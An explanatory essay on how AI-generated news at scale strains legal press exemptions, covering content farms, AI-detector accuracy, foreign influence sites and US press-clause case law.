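# Press and Commentary Exemptions When AI Systems Generate News at Scale

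## What press exemptions do and why automated news strains them

A press exemption frees news, commentary or editorials from a legal duty or limit that would otherwise apply. US election lawyers also call it the media exemption. Such exemptions exist in election law, defamation law, and laws that require people to disclose who they are or how they made something. Most rest on the assumption that people write and edit what a publisher puts out. Software can now write most of what a news site carries, which makes it harder to say who should have the exemption and what would count as evidence.

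Suppose a newspaper publishes a 600-word editorial urging its readers to elect a particular candidate to the US Congress. The newspaper has spent money to influence an election, which is roughly the kind of spending that US campaign finance law regulates. Yet under the press exemption it reports nothing to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces that law, and prints no notice of who paid. Now suppose a political action committee, an organisation that raises and spends money to influence elections, prints the same 600 words on a flyer and mails it to thousands of homes. The committee has to report the cost, and the flyer has to carry what the FEC calls a disclaimer, stating who paid for it and, where applicable, who authorised it. The media scholar Philip Napoli (2025) uses this comparison in *Distinguishing Journalism from Political Influence Operations* to explain the federal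 exemption, pointing out that the editorial and the flyer may contain exactly the same text.

The exemption also covers dealings with the candidate. An ordinary company may not coordinate such a message with a campaign, because the law treats the cost as a contribution and companies may not contribute to federal candidates. A newspaper company may generally discuss its endorsement with the candidate beforehand.

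So a regulator who had only the 600 words could not tell which rules applied, because that depends on who published the words and in what capacity. Legislatures accept this odd result because covering and commenting on campaigns is a newspaper's ordinary work. Without an exemption, every endorsement would count as campaign spending, and officials would have a reason to go through a newsroom's accounts and perhaps its sources. But the exemption also means that readers learn less about who paid, and a campaign that passes for a newspaper can avoid disclosure in the same way.

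### What the press is spared

In election law, then, the press escapes limits on spending and contributions, reports to the regulator, and the notice of who paid.

Defamation law, which deals with false statements that damage a reputation, gives narrower relief. Newspapers do lose defamation suits, but a publisher who fairly and accurately reports an official document or proceeding usually has a defence even if the document turns out to be wrong (the fair report privilege). A US politician who sues must also prove actual malice, that is, that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Much of this protection is open to anyone who publishes, so the term "press exemption" fits it only loosely. News organisations rely on it most because much of their work is repeating other people's accusations. *Inside a Surrey 'local news' site run by AI* (Vescera,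 2026) describes a Canadian site, Surrey Speak, that published false information about the Vancouver politician William Azaroff. A US court hearing a similar case would have to decide what the operator knew about a sentence the operator may never have read.

Disclosure laws require labels or registration. Many US states now regulate AI-generated media in political advertising, most commonly by requiring a disclaimer, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a review from the law firm Wiley. Other statutes require lobbyists or agents of foreign governments to register publicly. Legislators often exempt news organisations from both duties. A broadcaster, for example, needs some freedom to show a faked video of a candidate when reporting that it is fake.

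### Three kinds of test

Every exemption needs a way to decide who qualifies. Under a **format test**, a publication qualifies because it resembles a known medium, such as a newspaper, a broadcast or a news site. Massachusetts has an unusually pure example, although the benefit is income rather than relief from a duty. State law requires public notices, the paid announcements of hearings, auctions and bids, to run in printed newspapers. Kennedy (2026), in *How AI-generated local news coverage undermines those who are trying...*, reports that Justin Evans, who runs an online outlet with AI-drafted articles, is considering a print edition to become eligible, which he could do without changing the articles. Format tests look crude, but an official can apply one quickly, without deciding whether the journalism is any good.

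A **function test** grants the exemption because of what the speaker does, such as gathering news and publishing it to the public. In 2005 the FEC considered Fired Up, a company with no paid employees that ran a few "unabashedly progressive" political websites. *AO 2005-16*, an advisory opinion (a ruling on how the law applies to a requester's own plans), accepted the company as press because a primary function of its sites was to provide news and information and it kept editorial control. Open partisanship did not count against it, even if an article urged readers to vote for someone. The opinion also relied partly on the sites' resemblance to a newspaper or magazine, and real rules tend to mix the tests in this way.

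Under an **accountability test**, a publication qualifies if an identifiable person or organisation controls it and answers for it, regardless of what it looks like or how often it publishes. The European Union's AI Act requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, but lifts the requirement if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

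US election law has a loosely similar test, under which control can remove an exemption. Andy Mayberry, a candidate for Congress in Arkansas, co-owned a local newspaper and wrote a column in it. The FEC's *AO 2005-07* (2005) left the paper's even-handed news stories about the election exempt, but not his opinion columns. A test based on format could not have separated them, since both ran in the same newspaper.

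### From the newsroom to the chatbot

"Automated news" operations have little in common apart from the software, and they differ most in how much a person does before anyone reads the result.

At the Midcoast Villager in Camden, Maine, software follows local government meetings and summarises them, but only the reporters see the summaries, and they decide whether there is a story to pursue, Kennedy notes. At Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer, reporters gather the information, and a newly hired "AI rewrite specialist" has a chatbot turn it into articles and then checks the facts, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). Trattner's *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (2026) describes AI being used on more than 200 stories a day, with a person checking every one. These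 newsrooms are easy cases under any of the three tests.

Evans's outlet, South Shore News, is a harder case. It covers public meetings in 19 communities south of Boston, and Evans, its founder and editor, also sits on the elected board of the town of Whitman. Evans uses tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to turn videos of meetings into articles. The site tells readers that AI drafts the coverage, that the drafts are then reviewed and edited, and that it will correct errors they report. Kennedy finds the venture appalling, though he grants that Evans is open about the method and that some readers find it useful. It is unclear how thoroughly one editor can check accounts of that many meetings.

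Other outlets give more of the work to AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little supervision. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, recounts how Ryan Merket, founder of the US site RuntimeWire, gave its system a transcript from Black Hat, a computer-security conference, and the site published a story about six minutes later. Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, finds that publishers in Canada, Croatia and Italy also use AI to research, write and fact-check. The amount of human review varies between outlets, so the label "AI-native" is a poor guide to it.

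AI content farms go further, publishing large amounts of AI-written news without significant human oversight and without telling readers. They are usually funded by advertising, so volume matters more than accuracy. Content farms, whether or not they use AI, can also put real journalists' names on articles those journalists didn't write. CJR found that one site, Sriwijaya News, credited the television journalist Christiane Amanpour with dozens of articles a day, on subjects from soccer to the price of Bitcoin.

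A political site with no named staff may involve about as much human effort as a content farm, or a little more, but the effort has a different purpose. The Wire by Acutus appeared at the end of 2025 with articles on Senate races, AI policy and drug pricing. It had no masthead, bylines or named editors. In April 2026 Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, concluded that AI had produced nearly all of the site's content, based on an AI detector (software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text) and the site's code, which included a button marked "Generate Story Draft". Johnston's circumstantial evidence about who ran the site pointed towards a Republican public-relations firm, a connection that Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* took up in August 2026.

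A chatbot answering one person's question about the news is the furthest from a traditional newspaper. There may be no edition or front page, and perhaps no other reader sees the same words. Automated newsletters are a step in that direction. PatchAM, from the US local-news company Patch, uses an algorithm to choose its links to local stories, and CJR reports that readers complain every week about links to stories from the wrong Springfield. Established publishers are also moving towards chatbots. Apple has offered more than 20 news organisations a partnership that brings their journalism to users through its assistant, Siri, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* (2026). A newspaper's editor is responsible for its articles, but it is much less clear whether anyone is responsible in the same sense for an assistant's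 paraphrase of them.

### Why format has stopped being good evidence

Forty years ago, a campaign that wanted to pass its leaflets off as a newspaper would have needed writers, a printer, a convincing layout, and enough material to fill the pages every week, even when no election was near. Nearly all of that spending would have done nothing for the campaign. A real publisher bore the same costs to sell copies and advertising. A regulator who saw two years of weekly issues of news and regular commentary could therefore fairly infer that a real publisher produced them.

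The inference was never safe, because rich partisans have always been able to own newspapers, and networks of sites that look like local papers but serve a political interest existed before chatbots could write a passable article. Researchers call these networks "pink slime", after a cheap filler in ground meat. Still, imitating a local paper used to take money and patience, which kept some impostors out.

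The South Florida Standard published three stories a day, including weekends, and four on Easter Sunday. Its entire staff was invented, including an editor-in-chief described as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (2026), a Florida Trib investigation carried by the Miami public radio station WLRN, traced the site to Drew Chapin, who runs an online reputation business. Chapin showed a reporter how to make such a site. With a $10 domain name and a brief prompt, an AI assistant took 15 minutes to produce a "local news" site with a mission statement, masthead, invented staff and a batch of articles.

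Few people seem to read a site like this, which is a good reason not to exaggerate the harm to readers so far. Chapin told the reporters that the experiment had not worked very well, since search engines could distinguish a fake outlet from the New York Times. Kevin DeLuca, a Yale political scientist quoted in the same investigation, said that pink-slime sites in general draw little traffic. But low traffic does not make the format test any better, because the test does not consider readership. DeLuca worried that a campaign in need of good publicity could someday pay such sites to place an article.

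A regulator also cannot fix the problem by requiring more output. Napoli criticises the FEC for attending to form over substance, but still advises against a minimum quantity or frequency of stories because genuine newsrooms on small budgets publish little and irregularly. Software can publish every day, so a stricter minimum would exclude the smallest newsrooms before it excluded automated outlets.

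A test based on function holds up better than one based on format, but automation can imitate news gathering too. Acutus showed at least the outward signs of it. The site sent interview requests, apparently written by software, under the name of a reporter, Michael Chen, whom Johnston could not trace. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, said he had shared his thoughts with the site, and an article quoted him. An official could reply that emailing questions to experts is not reporting when a program does it for an undisclosed client. That may well be right, but it requires officials to examine who is asking and why, which a format test let them avoid.

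Accountability is harder to generate from a prompt, because software can invent an editor but cannot supply a real person who controls the site and can be taken to court. It can, however, make that person's role very small. The standfirst to Trattner's essay describes the difficulty: "The check is cheap for whoever did the work." A reporter who sat through the meeting can spot a wrong vote count in seconds. An editor who was not there has to watch the recording or approve the draft on trust.

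## How much news is written by AI, and who publishes it

Nobody knows what share of all news is now written by AI. Researchers have counted websites that look like AI content farms, run newspaper articles through AI detectors, and sampled the public web. The results can't be combined into one figure because some studies count sites, others articles, and others web pages.

### Counting content farms

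NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sites and sells the data to advertisers and technology firms, has counted AI-generated sites since the first months of ChatGPT. It had found 49 by May 2023, when the Verge reported on them in *AI is being used to generate whole spam sites*. It later found almost 1,000, according to The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*. By March 2026 the total was 3,006.

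Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, set four criteria, and a site has to meet all of them to enter NewsGuard's tracker:

1. There is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial part of the site's content.
2. There is strong evidence that the site publishes this content without significant human oversight.
3. An average reader could assume that people write the site, because of its layout, its bland name or other features typical of news sites.
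4. The site does not clearly disclose that AI produces its content.

The second criterion, a lack of human oversight, is the hardest to check from outside. NewsGuard's example of good evidence is a chatbot's error message left in a published article. This exposes careless operators, but an operator who removes the error messages and reads nothing else will look much like one who employs an editor. When NewsGuard (2026) announced a new detection service in March, its press release listed only three criteria and omitted human oversight. The omission may have been for brevity, but an outlet whose editor checks every AI draft without telling readers about the AI could count as a content farm under the shorter list and not under the longer one. A law that depends on who is responsible for a publication needs to classify such an outlet correctly.

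In the new service, a detector from Pangram Labs scans entire domains and scores each one for text that appears to come from a language model. NewsGuard's analysts then remove false positives and make the final decision, mostly about sites the software has already flagged. They look at disclosure, human bylines and other context, according to Trend Hunter's *NewsGuard Partners With Pangram to Launch AI Content Farm Tool* (2026), an article that discloses its own use of AI.

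NewsGuard's latest total, from March 2026, is 3,006 sites. It reports that the total more than doubled in a year and is growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. A year at 300 a month would have added 3,600 sites, more than the whole list, so the faster rate must be recent. Some of the acceleration may reflect faster detection rather than faster publishing, since the automated scanning was also new. At 300 a month, the total would have passed 5,000 by October.

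Counts like NewsGuard's are minimums, and possibly very low ones. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages. Manach started in 2024, when Google Alerts kept sending him to unfamiliar sites whose journalists turned out not to exist. The sites' articles were translations or paraphrases of other outlets' work. Differences in criteria and search methods could explain much of the gap between the two totals, but neither total can serve as an estimate of how many such sites exist.

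Manach found that fewer than 300 operators run most of the French sites, an average of 25 or more sites each. A regulator who wanted to hold someone responsible for the sites would have far fewer people to find than the number of sites suggests.

Political sites should be counted separately. In June 2024 NewsGuard knew of at least 1,265 "pink slime" outlets, more than the number of US newspaper sites, according to *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024). AI powered many of them, but the count was based on political motive. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, also applies the term to sites that exist only for cheap advertising money. He therefore called Prism, a group of AI-run local news sites in Michigan, pink slime, although an Interlochen Public Radio investigation (2026) found no sign that it spreads political information.

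Some operators buy established publications instead of starting new sites. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) describe how Brown Brothers Media bought publications on subjects such as space travel, parenting and business, and filled them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. Former insiders told them that the company had fired a large part of its writing staff. A regulator who relied on a publication's age or past reputation would have passed these sites easily. The same reporters wrote in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) that the company stopped publishing after the investigation, at least temporarily.

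### AI text in ordinary newspapers

Newspapers publish AI-written text too, not just content farms. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers put online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram's detector labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed, so it flagged 9.1% as containing at least some AI text.

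"Mixed" means that the detector classed some segments as human-written and others as machine-written. The label doesn't show how the software was used, so a reporter who had a chatbot tidy two paragraphs can end up in the same category as one who wrote only the opening. The sample leans towards local papers and excludes print-only papers and most that lack an RSS feed (an automatic list of new articles). The researchers also didn't weight the articles by readership, so the 9.1% is a share of articles published, and the share of articles read could be quite different.

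The use of AI is uneven. At papers with a circulation above 100,000, the detector flagged 1.7% of articles, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather scored highest of any topic, while war and crime scored low. Rates also varied widely by owner. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media had rates above 15%, while Hearst's was under 1%. Articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, had a rate of 31%. The researchers suspected that machine translation was misleading the detector, so they translated 300 English articles into 12 languages and tested them again. Translation usually lowered the scores, so it is unlikely to explain the high rate.

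Readers could rarely have known that AI was used. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 had a policy that allowed it, and two had one that prohibited it.

They also fact-checked 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation, a wrong statistic or a misdated event, in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. The software probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because newspapers with few editors use more AI and might well make more mistakes even without it. The check also left out mixed articles, where a person may have done more of the work. Even so, the errors published in those 41 articles suggest that nobody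 had read them carefully.

An earlier study, *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern at local papers. It examined over 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 and counted one as AI-written only if at least two of three detectors agreed. The AI-written share of opinion pieces rose about tenfold at local outlets after ChatGPT's release, and much less at major outlets. The tenfold rise is less dramatic than it sounds, because the share started close to zero and the study had only 1,352 local opinion pieces from 2023 and 2024. Some of the flagged broadcast and radio items were older-style templates, such as weather forecasts.

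The newspaper figures are more than a year old. According to the changelog for the Russell data, AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025), the team added articles up to June 2026 and re-scored everything with a newer version of the detector. The changelog gives no new overall percentage.

### Why the opinion pages matter

At large national papers, AI use appears rare in news articles but more common in opinion pieces. Russell and colleagues compared the two at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the summer of 2025. The detector flagged 4.56% of the opinion pieces and 0.71% of the news articles, a ratio of 6.4. It labelled about 86% of the flagged pieces in both groups as mixed, so entirely machine-written columns were rare.

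The researchers also examined 44,803 opinion pieces from the same papers over a longer period. The share flagged for AI use grew from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Most of the 219 writers with at least one flagged piece were occasional contributors, and the group included US senators and governors. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while veteran columnists hardly used AI.

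Commentary matters for press exemptions because it is where a newspaper is most likely to tell people how to vote, and 57% of the opinion pieces in the collection dealt mainly with politics and government. Commentary is also easier to automate than reporting. Somebody has to attend a council meeting, or at least get the recording, before software can write it up, but it can write an endorsement from a prompt and a candidate's website.

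If a legislature withdrew the exemption from AI-written commentary, some of the country's most established newspapers would be among the first publications to run into trouble, because of guest articles that outside contributors drafted with AI. An editor who accepted a senator's article might not know how the senator's office produced it, but the editor would still have chosen to run it, and the newspaper would be responsible for it as usual. An accountability test could therefore keep the exemption in place for such articles without anyone having to find out which sentences came from a chatbot.

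### The web as a whole

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study so far and covers web pages of every kind. It sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies large parts of the web, and estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has lately been rising by about eight percentage points a year.

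| Type of site | Pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu (mostly US universities) | 6.1% |
| .gov (US government) | 5.8% |

The researchers also ranked sites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, which are mostly those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. English-only pages were nearly twice as likely to contain AI text as pages with no English.

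None of these categories is news. A newspaper and a plumber can both have a .com address, so the 29.5% figure can't be applied to journalism. The study also measured all archived pages, including old ones, while the newspaper audit measured new articles. The results are at least compatible, since both studies found less AI text at large, well-known institutions than at small ones.

### What a detector score can prove

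Detectors sometimes miss AI-written text and sometimes flag text that a person wrote, which is called a false positive. Even when the false-positive rate is low, the chance that a particular flag is right depends on how much of the text being checked is AI-written.

If 100 of 10,000 articles are AI-written, a detector that catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text would flag 72 of the AI-written articles and about 446 of the 9,900 that people wrote. An official who acted on all 518 flags would be right only 14% of the time. In general, the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of texts that are AI-written, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate.

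The 72% and the 4.5% come from Visokay and colleagues, who tested a freely available version of Pangram's detector. They measured the 4.5% false-positive rate on pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing AI text. On bilingual pages the rate was 28.5%. Russell and colleagues ran a similar check on the commercial detector they used, which wrongly flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT, or 0.10%. The table applies all three false-positive rates and keeps the 72% fixed.

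| False-positive rate | Correct flags if 1% of texts are AI-written | Correct flags if 9% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (older opinion pieces, Russell and colleagues) | 88% | 99% |
| 4.5% (English-only web pages, Visokay and colleagues) | 14% | 61% |
| 28.5% (bilingual web pages, Visokay and colleagues) | 2% | 20% |

Correcting for false positives barely changes the newspaper audit's overall figure. At a rate of 0.10%, they would account for about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles. They matter more for the national papers' news pages, where the detector flagged only 0.71% of articles and perhaps one flag in seven was a mistake. Subtracting 0.10 percentage points from both the opinion and news rates would slightly increase the ratio of opinion to news, so the main finding there still appears to hold.

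A statute that used AI detection to decide individual cases would have to specify a detector, and a publication could lose its exemption because the vendor released an update. Visokay and colleagues ran two Pangram products on the same 20,100 pages from before 2022. The free model flagged 1,593 of them as AI-generated, while the commercial one flagged two. Russell and colleagues found that GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with Pangram on 88% of 1,000 articles.

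A regulator would not necessarily solve the problem of false positives by testing hundreds of articles from a site instead of one. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives tended to cluster within the same sites, apparently because the detector was reacting to page templates, so a site that publishes human-written articles could be flagged repeatedly for the same reason. The detector's high error rate on bilingual pages also means that a rule based on it would most affect outlets that serve readers in two languages.

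The same researchers warn against giving detector scores too much authority. In October 2026, for example, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

Most exemptions don't depend on whether AI wrote the text, so even a perfect detector couldn't determine whether they apply. It would flag both the Cleveland newsroom's checked articles and a content farm's unchecked ones, but not a campaign leaflet that a consultant wrote without AI and laid out as a newspaper. A detector's score is better used as a reason to look further, as in the investigation of The Wire by Acutus, where the site's own code supported the detector's result.

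### How many people read it

The size of the audience for AI-written news sites matters as much as the number of sites, because three thousand sites with no visitors would have little influence. There is much less evidence about audience size.

The best recent data come from DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports the company's finding that the number of "AI slop" sites, meaning domains with low-quality AI-generated content, rose more than fivefold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while traffic to them quadrupled. If both figures are right, average traffic per site fell by at least a fifth. Monthly ad requests from such pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September.

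Ad requests don't measure readership, because a page can send several during one visit and automated visitors can trigger them too. DoubleVerify's category also includes sites unrelated to news. The figures still show that the business is growing and that advertisers' systems are handling many more of these pages than at the start of the year.

Some operators claim very large audiences. Brown Brothers Media said in 2025 that its sites received more than 50 million page views a month. Harrison Dupré and Christian caution that traffic is hard to verify without access to a site's internal data. The figure could be true, because the company had bought publications that, unlike a new site with a $10 domain name, already had readers and appeared in Google's results.

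Chatbots may now offer new sites a way around that disadvantage. The "GEO" in the title of Flynn and Fischer's article stands for generative engine optimisation, which means writing pages so that AI systems will use them in their answers. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reported for the US public broadcaster NPR that ChatGPT was citing a network of such sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), when NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives, 19 of its responses, about half, cited at least one article from the network.

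One of those sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann. ChatGPT linked to the Beacon in a response to NPR that said McCann had the most detailed published plan on affordability. The Beacon is one of 10 sites that each promote a single House candidate, within a larger group of 37, and NPR couldn't find out who runs them. NPR's test didn't measure how many voters asked such questions or saw such answers. But it suggests that a site with little traffic of its own can still matter, because people can read the chatbot's answer without visiting the Beacon and seeing that it covers only one person.

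### Foreign influence sites

Governments and their allies also run sites of this kind, usually without registering as foreign agents. Researchers have studied how they use AI more closely than how domestic operators do. The best-documented early case is CopyCop, a network that the security company Recorded Future considers likely to be aligned with the Russian government. Its software copied articles from real news organisations, rewrote them with a political slant and published them under invented bylines.

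After Recorded Future exposed the CopyCop network on May 9, 2024, its operators registered 120 new domains to replace it, nearly all of them between May 10 and May 12, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). The new sites had names like Harrisburg Chronicle and more than 1,000 fake journalist profiles. On May 16 the Epoch Times, a conservative US newspaper, ran an article about a senator's warning of terrorism, and by the next day two CopyCop sites had published their own versions, each with a different headline and text. The operators had also become better at removing traces of the language model, which makes the articles harder to detect as AI-written.

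Recorded Future found little to no amplification of the network's AI-generated articles on social media. It expected the network's fewer, more targeted articles, which people had probably written, to have more effect. The method was still in use in March 2026, when NewsGuard linked 358 AI content farms to Storm-1516, another pro-Russian operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

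One good before-and-after study of AI's effect on output is *Generative propaganda*, by Morgan Wack of Clemson University and colleagues. It compared nearly 23,000 articles from before and after DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia, began using AI tools. The site's output of disinformation doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, and it covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers also showed articles from both periods to survey participants, who found the AI-assisted ones about as persuasive as the older ones.

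So the operators got more articles without a loss of quality, at least by the standards of propaganda. The study doesn't establish that the additional articles changed more minds, because people in a survey read what the researchers give them, whereas an obscure website has to attract readers first. The same reservation applies to *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, an earlier experiment that compared propaganda articles written by people with articles from GPT-3, a language model that is primitive by current standards. The researchers had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic so that their results wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad text, and they discarded any whose length was out of line with the human-written ones. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI (2024), concluded in a policy brief on the experiment that foreign actors could use AI to generate persuasive propaganda.

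Chatbots have so far repeated less foreign propaganda than the Kalamazoo example might suggest. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, whose researchers helped write 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, although some of the AI summaries at the top of search results called for more caution. This may be because fact-checkers and large news organisations write about prominent Russian falsehoods, which gives chatbots better sources to cite. A question about a House candidate's plan for affordability in southwest Michigan may turn up little besides the candidate's own material and a site like the Beacon.

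## Whether the US Constitution gives the press a status of its own

The First Amendment forbids Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Lawyers call the last four words the press clause and have never agreed on what it adds. If everyone already has freedom of speech, a separate freedom of the press either repeats that right or gives somebody an extra right. The constitutional scholar Robert Post, in *The Press and American Democracy* (2025), calls the wording "something of a puzzle".

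Whether the press has its own constitutional status affects how far legislatures can rewrite press exemptions now that software writes some of the news. If the First Amendment's Press Clause specifically protects news organisations, the Constitution may require some exemptions, and judges would ultimately decide whether an automated site counts as a news organisation. If the clause gives the same right to everyone who publishes, exemptions are mostly up to the legislature, which can narrow them, attach conditions or repeal them.

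### A technology or an institution

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that "the press" in the First Amendment meant the printing press, and that the clause secures everyone's right to use it and whatever has since replaced it. *Freedom for the Press as an Industry*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post that reprints the introduction to his law review article, lists the evidence. State constitutions and reference books of the period treated press freedom as a right of "every citizen", not just one trade. It covered people who wrote books and pamphlets, most of whom did not work in the newspaper trade. Volokh also found 15 court cases from 1784 to 1840 that treated the right as belonging equally to all who used the press, and found no lower court adopting the opposite view until the 1970s. He concedes that no single source may be conclusive, but thinks that together they strongly support his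 reading.

On this reading, a person who hires a printer or buys space in a newspaper has the same freedom as the newspaper's owner. A blogger therefore gets at least as much protection as the New York Times, which can't claim a privilege that would be unworkable if everyone had it.

Justice Potter Stewart is the main source of the institution reading. In a 1974 speech he argued that the founders wanted an organised check on government from outside it, and that the clause would otherwise be redundant. He pointed out that several early state constitutions protected the press but not speech in general. He repeated the point in *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), a case about access to a jail, writing that the separate mention of the press was "no constitutional accident". The British law professor Peter Coe compares this with Europe in *Achieving the press freedom telos*. The free-expression guarantee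 in the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't mention the press, yet the European Court of Human Rights gives the press special protection and in return expects it to follow the standards of responsible journalism.

Stewart had daily newspapers and other established media in mind. Sonja West's *Awakening the Press Clause* (2011) is less tied to traditional outlets, but West still wants to separate regular journalists from occasional commentators, using criteria that include news-related activities, regular publication and earning a living from the work. Her reason is largely practical, because some privileges, such as immunity from certain investigations, would be impossible to give to everyone and can exist only for a smaller group. The idea that the press has its own constitutional status still has prominent supporters, including Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who has spent most of a long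 career representing news organisations, in his lecture *Reviving the Press Clause* (2026).

Much of the dispute depends on what newspapers were like in the 1790s. The Volokh Conspiracy describes them as small enterprises that did no sustained investigative journalism, and notes that outsiders wrote some of their most important content, including the *Federalist* essays. Matthew Schafer, who presented a reply at the American Constitution Society's *"The Press": A Response to Professor Volokh* (2024), thinks this description badly underrates these newspapers.

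Schafer's larger objection, developed in 2026, is that Volokh offers a false choice between a right for everyone and a right for the newspaper industry alone. Early Americans may instead have understood press freedom as a right that everyone held but that applied in particular ways in certain settings, including journalism. They invoked it against censorship before publication, newspaper taxes, official favouritism among newspapers and demands that printers name their sources. They seem to have regarded these protections as necessary for keeping citizens informed rather than as favours to a trade. Schafer is fairly tentative about this and asks for more research.

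The three views lead to different results for an automated site. Under Volokh's reading, the operator of a content farm is using a communications technology and has the same rights as the Times, so a court never has to decide whether the site is press. West's criteria would require the court to decide. Software can easily meet some of them, since a content farm publishes every day and its owner may live off the advertising, but the site lacks the time and expertise that West expects journalists to put in. Under Schafer's approach, the court would look at the particular protection in dispute. A site that only rewrites other outlets' stories has no confidential source to protect, but it could still object if a state taxed it for criticising the governor.

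### What the Supreme Court has decided

The Supreme Court's cases mostly favour Volokh's reading, although few of them had to choose between the two readings. In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), the city had prosecuted Alma Lovell for handing out religious tracts without the city manager's written permission, and argued that she was "not a member of the press". The Court struck down the ordinance requiring permission because it amounted to licensing and censorship, and held that the liberty of the press covers pamphlets and leaflets as well as newspapers.

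In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the First Amendment did not give reporters a right to withhold confidential sources from grand juries. The reporters had seen drug-making or covered radical groups, and had refused to testify about it. The Court reasoned in part that judges would have to decide who qualified for such a right, when press freedom belongs to the "lonely pamphleteer" as much as to a large publisher. Justice Lewis Powell, whose vote made the majority, wrote separately that judges should weigh each claim on its facts, and many lower courts have treated his opinion as controlling. Reporters therefore often have some protection, but its constitutional basis is uncertain.

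Two years later, newspapers won one of their clearest victories in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*. The Court unanimously struck down a Florida law requiring any newspaper that attacked a candidate to print the candidate's reply for free, because choosing what to print, fairly or unfairly, is a matter of editorial judgment. The ruling protected the newspaper's control over its own pages, and other publishers have since relied on the same principle.

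*First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) concerned companies outside the news business. Massachusetts prohibited banks and business corporations from spending money to influence most referendums. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban, reasoning that the First Amendment stops the government from limiting the "stock of information" available to the public. Chief Justice Warren Burger joined the majority and wrote a concurrence on the press clause. He found no evidence that the framers had intended a privilege for press institutions, but acknowledged that the Court had "not yet squarely resolved" whether the clause grants one.

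In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special state tax on paper and ink, which had an allowance that left a few large newspapers paying most of it. The Court reasoned that a government able to tax the press separately can use the tax as a threat. Newspapers still have to pay ordinary taxes and obey ordinary employment law. The decision is about as close as the Court has come to a protection specific to the press, but it only protects the press from being treated worse than others and doesn't entitle it to better treatment.

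Michigan barred corporations from spending general funds to support or oppose candidates, but exempted media companies. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), the Court upheld both the ban and the exemption. It reasoned that media companies devote their resources to collecting information and passing it on, which gave the state a good reason to exempt them even if the Constitution didn't require it to. The Court upheld a federal exemption on similar grounds in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003).

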